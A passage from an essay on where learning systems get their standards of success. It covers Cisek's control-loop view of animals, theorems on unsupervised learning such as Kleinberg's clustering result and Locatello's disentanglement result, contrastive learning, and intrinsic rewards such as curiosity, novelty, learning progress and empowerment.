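A mapping from inputs to outputs seems to contain no standard. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs would learn just as well if somebody swapped the two labels throughout the training set, and nothing inside the network would make the new answers wrong. But Cisek concedes that a control system is a special case of an input–output system, one whose input depends on its output. If input–output systems could never have their own standards, then animals, which are control systems, could not have them either. So the premise has to mean that turning inputs into outputs is not *enough* to give a system a standard, and the argument then depends on what a control loop adds.

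The claim that AI systems only turn inputs into outputs fits an image classifier well but a reinforcement learner badly. The movements of Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, from the first section, determine what its camera will show next and whether its battery will run flat. It returns to the charger when its charge is low, much as Cisek's early animals looked for food. Its input depends on its output, so it is a control system, or close to one. This example is consistent with Cisek's conclusion about AI, since the designers chose the robot's rewards, but it contradicts the reason he gives for that conclusion. A thermostat shows the problem more clearly, because it is purely a control system and somebody else chose its set point. Cisek writes that the organisation into negative feedback loops "gives purpose" to an animal's behaviour. If feedback alone did that, the thermostat would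 also have a purpose of its own.

There is considerable evidence that brains are control systems. Cisek's best-known illustration is a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. The player can watch the ball, move forward if their gaze starts to drop and back if it starts to rise, and keep level with the ball sideways. Holding the gaze angle steady brings the player to where the ball comes down, without having to calculate its path, allow for the wind or predict where it will land. Virtual reality experiments that altered what players saw indicate that they do use this method. Brain recordings also fit poorly with the idea that the brain first perceives, then thinks, then acts. Visual signals reach some motor areas within 50 milliseconds, sooner than they reach areas involved in recognising objects, and researchers have found decision-related activity almost everywhere they have looked,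 including regions only a few connections away from the muscles.

This evidence is mostly about how the brain reaches its targets, not where the targets come from. The outfielder, for example, controls a gaze angle, and keeping it steady has nothing to do with being fed, warm or safe. It matters because of the rules of baseball, which other people wrote.

Premise 4 is convincing for hunger but much less so for many human goals. Cisek could answer that lower loops serve higher ones, as swimming serves feeding and feeding serves the nutrient level. Similarly, a professional outfielder catches balls to earn a living. But a hunger striker pursues a political aim by deliberately acting against the nutrient level, which was supposed to be the variable that the other loops serve.

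Cisek's account also has difficulty with some animals. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die, which is a failure by the standard of continued functioning but a success by the standard of reproduction. Cisek names metabolism and replication as the two basic functions of all living things, but he describes metabolism, not replication, as closed-loop control. His account therefore explains the salmon's earlier feeding better than their final migration.

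A further problem is that an animal can control only what it can detect. Sweetness normally goes with food, so a rat that seeks it will usually do well. But rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet and supplies no energy. The designer of the vacuum-cleaning agent had the same problem. Something other than the rat settled which signals it would treat as good.

### Passive models and agents with tools

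In his 1999 paper, Cisek also used control to explain meaning. Philosophers and AI researchers had long asked how a symbol inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. Cisek answered that internal signals have meaning for an organism because they help control its interactions with the world and, ultimately, meet its needs.

*Generating Meaning* (2024), which he wrote with Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Andy Clark and Karl Friston, applies a similar idea to generative AI. Brains and generative AI systems both learn models that predict what comes next. But an animal uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to predict what the animal will sense as a result of its own actions. The animal can also test its model by intervening, for example by stepping on a branch that it believes will bear its weight. Pezzulo and his co-authors call the models of generative AI passive because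 the systems learn them without such interventions, and they argue that acting on the world is essential to genuine understanding.

An agent that uses tools intervenes and sees what follows, so "passive" doesn't describe it while it works. When the coding agent in the previous section changed the quiz program's multiplication routine, it was testing a prediction about where the fault lay. If the quiz had still rejected 408, the agent would have learned at once that the prediction was wrong. "Passive" does still describe the next-token prediction with which the agent's training began. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which developers build such agents. They think these models neglect actions and episodic memory (memory for particular events), among other things. The software around a model can make up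 for some of this, for instance by running the model's programs and keeping a log of what it has already tried.

The other half of the 2024 argument is more convincing. An animal's interactions sustain its life, unlike the coding agent's. If the quiz keeps rejecting correct answers, the teacher loses something but the agent doesn't. However, *Generating Meaning* is mainly about understanding, and an agent might come to understand quiz programs thoroughly by testing its ideas on them, without having its own standard for what a quiz should do.

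The theory behind the paper, *active inference*, does not settle where standards come from. In this theory, an animal acts so that its sensations match what it expects, and a healthy animal expects, among other things, to be warm and fed. An engineer can write a program that works this way but has to supply the expectations, so the engineer still sets the criterion, as an expectation instead of a reward.

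### Lee on goals of one's own

In *Birth of Intelligence* (2020), Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, defines intelligence as an ability that living things evolved to solve problems for their own benefit, which ultimately means survival and replication. On this view, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person is an instrument of human intelligence, because people chose the problem and benefit from the solution. Lee thinks machines would need something like a life of their own, including the ability to replicate, before they could be intelligent in their own right.

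Lee's emphasis on replication accounts for the salmon, whose last journey counts as a success by that standard. But no animal can sense how many descendants it has, so the animal does not judge itself by replication. Cisek's standard has the advantage that the animal can use it. A hungry animal, for example, can detect its hunger and stop when it has eaten enough.

Lee's thesis is also harder to test. Recordings and experiments could count against Cisek's claims about brains, but no feat of problem-solving could count against Lee's thesis. Even a machine that solved every open problem in mathematics at somebody's request would still be an instrument by his definition. One can accept that definition and still raise everything of interest by asking how capable a system could become while its goals remained other people's. The definition does not answer that question. Lee and Cisek do agree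 that animals differ from present machines in whose interests their problem-solving serves, and both trace an animal's interests to its being alive.

### Did evolution supervise the animal?

The first section left open whether natural selection counts as an external supervisor. Selection set the animal's desirable nutrient level by eliminating animals that began to look for food too late. If that makes selection a supervisor, Cisek is only contrasting two external sources of standards.

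Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the brain in a way that fits this objection. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and could learn to drive a car or produce language, and a steering subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem follows relatively fixed rules, "hand-coded" by evolution, that guide learning much as a programmer's reward function guides a reinforcement learner. Cisek also places the high-level control of hunger in the hypothalamus, so the objection can draw on his own account of the brain.

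The usual answer to such a comparison would be that an animal never receives a signal from selection. When a labeller tells a network that a photograph shows a dog, the network changes as a result. Now take two sisters from the same litter, one of which starts to look for food when her nutrient level falls below 60, and the other only when it falls below 20. In a long dry season the second sister starves. Neither sister learns anything from this death. The survivor still looks for food at 60, and most of her offspring do the same. After many generations the population has changed, but each animal in it was guided by its own hunger and none ever received a correction.

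Cisek does not offer this reply in his chapter, but his description of evolution supports it. He writes that evolution produces variations on an existing animal without identifying any problems. Variations spread if they happen to cope with something that used to be a problem. Selection also depends only on whether the whole organism survives, so no single part is assessed separately. Cisek uses these points to argue that the brain does not divide into modules for separate computational problems. They also make selection an odd supervisor, because it has no aim, does not observe individual actions and has no contact with the learner.

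The reply refutes the narrow claim that animals have a labeller or a scorer. It gives much less support to the contrast with machines, because a machine does not receive its designer's decision as a signal either. The programmers who wrote the chess program's scoring rule need never communicate with it again. The program gets its scores from a piece of code, as the animal gets its hunger from the hypothalamus. If hunger belongs to the animal because selection sends it no signals, then winning belongs to the chess program once its programmers stop communicating with it.

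Whether anyone intended a standard appears to make little difference to whose standard it is. Defenders of the contrast might disagree, because the programmers wanted a program that wins, whereas selection has no goal, so an animal's hunger serves no outsider's plan. But a river's course serves no outsider's plan either, and a river has no standard of success. Intended standards can also belong to the animal. Breeders of meat chickens deliberately chose the fastest-growing birds for generation after generation, which produced birds with enormous appetites. Those appetites suit the breeders' purposes, yet a broiler chicken's hunger seems to be as much its own as a wild jungle fowl's.

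A better defence is to consider what would happen if the standard were reversed. A chess program with its scores swapped would learn to lose but keep running as well as before, and someone else would have to notice the fault. An animal whose hunger was reversed, so that it swam away from food whenever its nutrient level was low, would starve, and the reversed standard would disappear with it. The animal's standard therefore helps determine whether the animal survives. The test gives the same result for the broiler chicken as for the jungle fowl, because it concerns what hunger does for the bird now, not how the bird came to have it. The thermostat fails the test because, with its switch wired backwards, it would heat a hot room indefinitely without harming itself.

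This seems to be the most defensible version of Cisek's argument. It relies on the connection between what a system controls and whether it lasts, rather than on feedback control, which many machines have. It doesn't exclude machines in principle. The can-collecting robot fails the test only in part. If the penalty for a flat battery were reversed, the robot would soon stop in a corridor, but someone could recharge it and it would carry on where it left off, whereas nobody can revive a starved animal. Work on artificial homeostasis tries to tie a machine's standards more closely to its survival. The simulated creatures of the first section come closer still, since a creature whose inherited rewards led it away from food would soon die. But it would die only because of a rule that people could delete with a single edit, whereas an animal's cells stop working without energy regardless of any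 rule people write.

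## What unlabelled data can and cannot decide

An animal that needs food has a reason to tell berries from pebbles. A machine has no such need, and it may not be able to learn which distinctions matter from unlabelled data alone. For example, four cards showing a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square can be divided perfectly into two groups by either colour or shape. More cards of the same four kinds would not help the machine choose, because both groupings would still fit.

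It is tempting to reply that the learner should group the cards that are most similar. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a result, known as the ugly duckling theorem, that shows what is wrong with this reply. Let every subset of the cards count as a property. Being red, for example, is the subset that contains the two red cards. Four cards have 16 subsets, and two cards share a property when a subset contains both of them. Each of the other two cards can then be in the subset or out of it, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 shared properties. The red circle and the red square share these:

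- being red
- being any card except the blue circle
- being any card except the blue square
- being one of the four cards

The red circle and the blue square also share four properties, with "being the red circle or the blue square" in place of "being red". Every pair of cards shares exactly four, so no pair is more alike than any other. By the same count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

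Which properties look contrived depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. In English, "being the red circle or the blue square" looks like a contrived property that nobody should count. But suppose a language has words for colours, none for shapes, and the word "dax" for red circles and blue squares. Its speakers would have to define a circle as a card that is either red and dax or blue and not dax, which sounds just as contrived.

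Real learners avoid Watanabe's tie because they never count all the subsets. A program that compares photographs of the cards pixel by pixel will group the cards by colour, because the red circle and the red square differ only at the corners, whereas the red circle and the blue circle differ across the whole figure. If a black-and-white camera records red and blue as the same grey, the program will group the cards by shape. Whoever chose the camera and the comparison method therefore also determined the grouping, probably without thinking about it.

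### Kleinberg's clustering theorem

*Clustering* means sorting unlabelled items into groups. It usually starts after somebody has decided how to measure the distance between any two items, so one might expect the distances to settle the rest. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, listed three simple conditions for a method that takes a set of distances and returns one division into groups:

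- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups, so centimetres and inches give the same result.
- *Richness*: every possible division of the items is the method's answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method can meet all three. By richness, some set of distances must lead the method to put each of the four cards in a group of its own. Suppose the largest of these distances is 10. Take any other set of distances, with a smallest distance of, say, 2, and multiply them all by 5. Every distance is now at least 10, so no two cards are closer than they were in the first arrangement, and by consistency the method must keep all four apart. By scale invariance, multiplying the distances does not change the grouping,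 so the method must have kept the cards apart before the multiplication too. The method therefore puts the four cards in separate groups whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. One common method starts with every item on its own and keeps joining the two nearest groups, which means that it needs a rule for when to stop:

| The method stops when | Condition it breaks | What somebody has to choose |
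|---|---|---|
| Two groups remain | Richness, since it never returns three groups | The number of groups |
| The nearest groups are more than 3 cm apart | Scale invariance | The length |
| The nearest groups are further apart than a tenth of the greatest distance | Consistency | The fraction |

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, attribute the conflict to how Kleinberg set up the problem. They describe data with six good groups, which move in ways that consistency allows until three larger groups stand out. The six groups are no worse than before, but the three are now better, and consistency forbids a method from switching to them. They therefore propose scoring divisions instead of choosing one. Consistency then requires only that such a change not worsen the existing division's score, so another division can score better. All three conditions are compatible in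 this form. One of their scores divides each item's distance to the nearest group centre by its distance to the second nearest and averages the results, with lower scores being better. An item 2 cm from one centre and 8 cm from the next contributes 0.25 to the average.

Another solution is to return groups within groups. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, point out that tightening a group can reveal two tighter halves inside it. A single division must leave out either the halves or the whole, but a hierarchy can include both. They prove that hierarchical versions of Kleinberg's conditions can all be met together, even with a fourth condition that renaming the items must not change the result. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) finds that Kleinberg's conditions also conflict in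 networks, where only some pairs of items are linked, and proposes a different consistency condition that avoids the conflict.

These replies remove the contradiction but still leave a choice. Ackerman and Ben-David offer several scores that satisfy their conditions. Kuroda and colleagues prove that uncountably many hierarchical methods satisfy theirs, and that no single one finds every group the others find. The methods all agree on groups that are far enough apart. If colour differences between the cards were a hundred times larger than shape differences, there would be little disagreement about grouping them by colour.

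The original puzzle of whether to group the four cards by colour or by shape remains, though. Suppose the cards are at the corners of a square, so that each is 1 unit from the card of the same colour, 1 unit from the card of the same shape and 1.41 units from the card that shares neither. Swapping the red square and the blue circle leaves the pattern of distances unchanged but puts the colour groups where the shape groups were. Ackerman and Ben-David also require a score to ignore the identity of the items, so any score they accept must rate the two groupings equally. The score described above gives both 0.71. Under the fourth condition of Kuroda and colleagues, a hierarchy that contained the colour groups would also have to contain the shape groups. The two groupings cut across each other and cannot be in one hierarchy, so every method that meets the condition has to leave out both.

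### Separating the factors behind the data

Some researchers want a learner to find the separate factors that produce the data, such as colour and shape, and not just groups. Suppose a computer draws each card using two hidden numbers. One sets the colour, from blue to red, and the other sets the shape, from square to circle. A learner sees only the finished cards and describes each one with two numbers of its own. The description is *disentangled* if a change in colour alone affects only one of the learner's numbers, and a change in shape alone affects only the other.

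Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. The easiest case to follow is one in which the hidden numbers z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, or Gaussian. Their joint probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^−(z₁² + z₂²)/2

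This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0). A plot of many cards' hidden numbers is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These too are independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. So a second computer could draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them into a colour and a shape, and produce each card as often as the first computer does. Its basic factors are u₁ and u₂, and changing u₁ alone alters both the colour and the shape. A description that is disentangled for the first computer is therefore entangled for the second. The learner cannot determine which computer drew the cards, even from infinitely many of them.

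The same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. If each of the two hidden numbers is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the cloud is square, and a rotation alone would be detectable. But stretching the square into a round cloud, rotating it, and squeezing it back gives the same square with the two factors mixed. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that any two or more independent factors that vary continuously can be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the data.

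A learner can still succeed if it has an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some answers over others that fit the data equally well. The bias has to suit the data. A preference for describing cards by colour and shape would help with the first computer's cards but mislead the learner with the second's. Inductive biases can act as hidden success criteria because they determine which of two equally good fits counts as better.

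### Choosing a model without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the biases in existing methods were good enough in practice. They took six methods in which one network compresses a picture into ten numbers and a second network rebuilds the picture from them. In each method, an extra term in the objective function encourages the ten numbers to capture separate factors. They trained every method on seven sets of simple pictures, using six strengths of this term and 50 random seeds for each strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed sets a network's starting values, among other things. Because they knew the factors behind every picture, they could measure how well each model had separated them.

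On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a lucky seed, a run with poor settings often scored higher than an unlucky run with good settings.

Anyone using these methods on new data would therefore need to recognise a good run, and the researchers found no reliable way to do so without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately the second network rebuilt the pictures, had no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also tried choosing the settings that had scored best elsewhere and comparing the result with a model picked at random:

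| Where the settings had scored best | How often they did at least as well as a random pick |
|---|---|
| Same pictures, same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% |
| Different pictures, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different pictures, different measure | 54.9% |

A coin toss would be right about half the time, so good settings hardly carried over to new data. The measures are also open to question. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, reports that they do not always rate the same representations as disentangled. Models with higher scores also did not reliably need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

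The experiment used small pictures and methods that are now old, so it does not rule out better methods. Locatello and colleagues tried only six strengths for each method, and they acknowledge that other strengths might have worked better. The theorem is harder to get around, but it applies to learners that see isolated samples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, recommend giving the learner additional information, such as a few labels or weaker forms of supervision. Their earlier paper also suggests telling the learner which samples belong together, showing it sequences in time, and letting it interact with things.

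### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that labels are not enough either. As Hernandez-Garcia (2020) summarises it in *Rethinking supervised learning*, no learning algorithm is better than any other at classifying unseen data, averaged over all possible distributions of data.

Suppose somebody has marked each of the four cards as winning or losing. The learner finds out that the red circle and the red square win and the blue circle loses, and has to predict the blue square. A learner that follows colour will predict a loss. There are 16 ways to mark four cards, and for each way of marking the first three, the fourth wins in one case and loses in the other. Any rule for predicting the fourth card from the first three is therefore right in 8 cases and wrong in 8, whether it follows colour or predicts the opposite.

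The average gives all 16 cases equal weight, but in the world some cases are more likely than others. If people who make up card games usually go by colour, the learner that relies on colour will usually be right. The difference is greater with 100 cards, because nearly all the possible markings look like a series of coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. Real fruit, faces and sentences are much more regular. The theorem is therefore compatible with excellent learning, but a learner that does well succeeds partly because its assumptions happen to suit the world it is in.

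Hernandez-Garcia accepts that the theorem has had little effect on applications, because engineers build in many assumptions even when they call their methods unsupervised. For instance, a program that gives each item its nearest neighbour's category assumes that nearby items belong together. He concludes that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion" and would rather call all these methods supervised. He also describes natural selection as a supervisory signal.

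He is right that no learner starts without assumptions. But calling every assumption "supervision" ignores the distinction the first section drew between the labeller, the designer and the history of selection. Someone who decides once that an object's position in a photograph doesn't matter does far less than someone who labels a million photographs, and leaves the learner far more to find out.

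### Contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* is a form of self-supervised learning that trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph. It shows how a small amount of human guidance can go a long way. A well-known version is SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of photographs and makes two copies of each, altering every copy at random by cropping it, flipping it, changing its colours or blurring it.
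2. A network turns each copy into a list of numbers.
3. The program compares the lists and gives every pair of copies a similarity s between −1 and 1.
4. It computes a loss, which is low when each copy is similar to its partner from the same photograph and dissimilar to all the others.
5. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss and starts again with a new batch.

For a copy i whose partner is j, the loss is

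ℓ = −ln( e^(s(i,j)/τ) / Σ e^(s(i,k)/τ) )

where the sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself. The designers choose the number τ. A smaller τ makes the copies that are most easily mistaken for the partner count for more.

A batch of the four cards gives eight copies, so each copy has seven candidates for its partner. If all seven are equally similar to it, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1/7 and the loss is 1.95. Suppose that training, which uses no labels for what the cards show, raises the partner's similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other six similarities to 0. With τ set to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.50 and the loss falls to 0.69.

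Whoever chooses the alterations decides whether the network describes the cards by shape or by colour, which the data alone leave open. Suppose the program recolours each copy at random, so that one copy of the red circle may come out red and the other blue. Colour then doesn't help the network find a copy's partner. The network can learn to rule out the squares, but it cannot tell copies of the two circles apart, so at best it can narrow the seven candidates to three. It ends up describing the cards by shape. If the program instead keeps the colours and bends the outlines until circles and squares look alike, the network ends up describing the same cards by colour.

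The alterations also distinguish between the two computers that draw cards from hidden numbers. Suppose a card has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, and recolouring it changes z₁ to −1 but leaves the shape number z₂ at 1. Then u₁ changes from 1.41 to 0, and u₂ from 0 to 1.41. Only z₂ is the same in both copies, so a network trained to extract what the copies have in common will find shape and not a mixture. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not rule this out, because the learner now has pairs of cards as well as single ones, and the person who wrote the recolouring step decided what the two cards in a pair would share. But if every alteration preserves both shape and size, it also preserves any mixture of them, and the pairs do not separate the two.

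Hernandez-Garcia describes altering images as a way to build knowledge of human vision into a network. People recognise a dog in sunshine or shade and on the left or right of a picture, so a network that ignores these differences will usually suit them. But if its designers altered colours strongly, the same network may be bad at telling ripe tomatoes from green ones. Other self-supervised tasks also rely on assumptions. In one he mentions, the program rotates a picture and the network has to predict the angle. This works only for pictures with a right way up, such as holiday photographs, and pictures of cells under a microscope generally don't have one.

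The choice of training data also matters. Cropping is a useful alteration for ordinary photographs because people tend to centre their subject, so two crops are likely to show the same thing. Hasson and colleagues give a related example, in which the face-recognition network FaceNet would be worse at telling East Asian faces apart if it were trained only on Western faces, even with the same formula and design.

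Self-supervised learning works well both because its designers choose assumptions that suit the later uses and because the data contain much structure that the designers never had to specify. For example, next-token prediction rewards a model only for predicting text, yet Hasson and colleagues cite evidence that language models also learn some grammar. Similarly, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs may need only a few labelled ones to learn to recognise dogs, because it already represents photographs in a way that makes dogs easy to pick out.

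### What a learner can recover, and under which assumptions

*Identifiability theory* is an attempt to state exactly which assumptions are enough. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on self-supervised learning should be based on this theory, explains it with an imaginary renderer, a program that turns factors such as object type, colour and lighting into a picture. The theory is about when a learner can work backwards from the pictures to the factors. A definite answer requires further assumptions, for instance about how the factors vary or what kind of renderer produced the pictures.

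*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to learning by prediction, and concludes that such learning can provably recover randomly varying signals despite irrelevant variation. The paper includes simulations and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion, but someone still has to judge whether a particular collection of videos or recordings meets those assumptions, based on what they know about its source.

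Learning from sequences is attractive because nobody has to program the alterations. A person who walks round a chair sees it from many angles in quick succession, and Hernandez-Garcia suggests that the brain uses this gradual change as implicit supervision. A machine with a camera could treat successive frames as pairs in the same way. This would rest on the assumption that whatever stays the same from one moment to the next is what matters. That assumption is useful for recognising chairs, but it would be a bad guide for amphioxus, the small sea animal from the previous section, which has to notice a sudden shadow and flee.

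A program could also try many assumptions and keep the best, but then it needs a way to tell which is best. Hernandez-Garcia observes that researchers have usually judged self-supervised image networks by how accurately they classify a labelled collection such as ImageNet. When researchers keep the image alterations that score highest on this test, the labels influence what the network learns to ignore, even though it never sees a label during training.

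## Rewards computed inside the agent

A reinforcement learner collects its own data by acting, unlike a contrastive learner, which is given its photographs, so it needs a way to choose where to go. The reward for a task often provides no guidance at first. If a robot receives a reward only for reaching the far end of a maze, it may wander at random for days without receiving any. Researchers therefore often add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's software computes from the agent's own knowledge or abilities, such as how badly it predicted what it has just seen. A reward for the task itself, such as a game score, is *extrinsic*.

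Suppose an agent can enter any of three rooms. The first is bare. The second has a piano, and each key always plays its own note. The third has a television with 80 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random every second. Different intrinsic rewards will send the agent to different rooms.

### Prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward is the agent's own mistake. The agent sees xₜ, takes an action aₜ, predicts what it will see next, and receives

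r = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features, and f is the agent's prediction of that list. The reward is the squared distance between the two. The training program keeps adjusting f to reduce this distance, so the agent stops getting reward for observations it has learned to predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed rewards of this kind in 1991 as a model of curiosity and boredom.

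The agent soon leaves the bare room, because it can predict a blank wall perfectly. It stays at the piano longer, until it has learned which note each key produces. But it never leaves the third room, because it can't learn to predict the random pixels on the television. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 20 for the whole screen, and practice doesn't reduce it. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. The same problem can occur without randomness. If the agent's network is too small to learn the notes, the agent will never leave the piano either.

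Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. They used the game scores only to assess the agents. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals part of the game's aim. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

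The agents with the best features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

A randomly acting player is easy to beat, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did even worse than that. Still, it is surprising that most scores rose without any reward for scoring. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. In Breakout, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, whereas losing brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and so avoids. If this is right, removing the score did not remove the designers'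 influence, because they had put the points and the novelty in the same places.

The choice of features also affected the results. Prediction from raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from a fixed network with random settings worked well. Features from a network trained to identify the agent's action from two successive pictures did slightly better, outperforming the random features in 55% of the Atari games. Such a network tends to keep information about what the agent can affect and discard the rest, such as passing clouds. The choice of φ thus determines which events can cause prediction errors, much as the choice of image alterations determined what a contrastive learner would ignore.

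The team had not noticed a noisy-TV problem in the games, so they created one by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. In this test, the agents also earned a reward for reaching the last room. The television slowed learning drastically, though with enough time some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

### Novelty measured by a random network

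*Random network distillation* rewards an agent for seeing things unlike those it has seen before. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f that has random settings and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on everything the agent sees, and the reward is the copying error:

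r = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

The error is small for familiar observations, which f̂ has trained on, and large for unfamiliar ones. The agent does not have to predict what happens next, so randomness alone does not produce an error. Suppose the television switches at random between ten still pictures. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep receiving reward, because it can never predict the next picture. But f̂ can learn all ten, after which the novelty reward disappears. Static is harder to learn because an 80-pixel screen has about 10²⁴ possible pictures, so practically every one is new. The reward then fades only to the extent that training on some pictures of static helps with others.

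The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may have to take hundreds of correct steps between one reward and the next. Most runs covered about two billion frames of play. The agents in this comparison received the game score as well as any intrinsic reward:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the novelty reward | 8,152 |
| Agent with a prediction-error reward | 400 |
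| Agent with the game score only | 2,497 |
| Best earlier method without demonstrations or access to the game's memory | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The prediction-error agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the last action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway therefore couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through, so the doorway unintentionally acted as a noisy television.

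Once the novelty agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off a disappearing bridge. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous positions stay rewarding because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

### Learning progress

Neither reward asks whether the agent is learning anything. Schmidhuber, and later Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, proposed rewarding the improvement in an agent's predictions instead of their errors. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) gives the usual calculation, which compares the predictor's error in the same situation before and after an update:

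r = e(before) − e(after)

Suppose each visit to the piano halves the agent's error, which starts at 16, and that the agent already predicts 0.5 for every pixel of the television:

| Visit | Error at the piano | Progress at the piano | Error at the television | Progress at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

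An agent rewarded for prediction error will always choose the television, while one rewarded for learning progress will choose the piano until it has almost nothing left to learn there, and then look for something else.

Measuring progress reliably is harder than defining it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, point out that a single comparison of errors can come out negative by chance even when the agent has learned something. They therefore train a second network, g, to estimate the error that the previous version of the predictor would have made on average, and reward the agent with

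r = g(xₜ, aₜ) − ln(current error)

where g estimates the logarithm of the earlier error. They prove that this reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information about how its world works. The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise follows a bell curve, and they concede that it is difficult to say what happens otherwise.

The logarithm also affects what the agent prefers. Reducing the error from 2 to 1 at the piano earns a reward of 0.69, while reducing it from 100 to 90 at a much harder instrument earns only 0.11. With plain subtraction, the harder instrument would earn ten times the reward of the piano. A programmer's decision to take logarithms can therefore determine whether an agent practices what it nearly knows or starts on something difficult.

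Hou and colleagues compared several rewards in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In a noisy version of the simulation, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its view with random numbers.

| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
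| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, with features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was available, as its designers had hoped. But its lead over disagreement was small compared with the variation among its five runs, and without noise it explored less than either disagreement or prediction error. The features meant to ignore whatever the agent can't control did not protect against the noise, presumably because the agent itself triggered it. On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues report meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million to do as well.

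Researchers have not agreed on what counts as progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network's error can stay flat, or even rise for a while, as the network reorganises itself. A reward based on the change in error would then wrongly indicate that the agent had stopped learning or was forgetting, and might lead it to abandon a task just before a breakthrough. The paper instead proposes a signal based on how the network's internal numbers are changing. It describes all such measures, including its own, as stand-ins for a quantity that nobody has exactly defined.

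### Empowerment

*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being in a position to do many different things. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, compare it to the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello. A player who doesn't yet know what to do should generally keep that number high. They define empowerment as

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

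A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about S′, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Their difference, I, measures how much the action determines what the agent will sense. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions.

Take an agent on a grid that can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and that senses its own position. Every action has a definite result, so H(S′ | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of squares where the agent could end up. A wall blocks any move into it and leaves the agent where it was:

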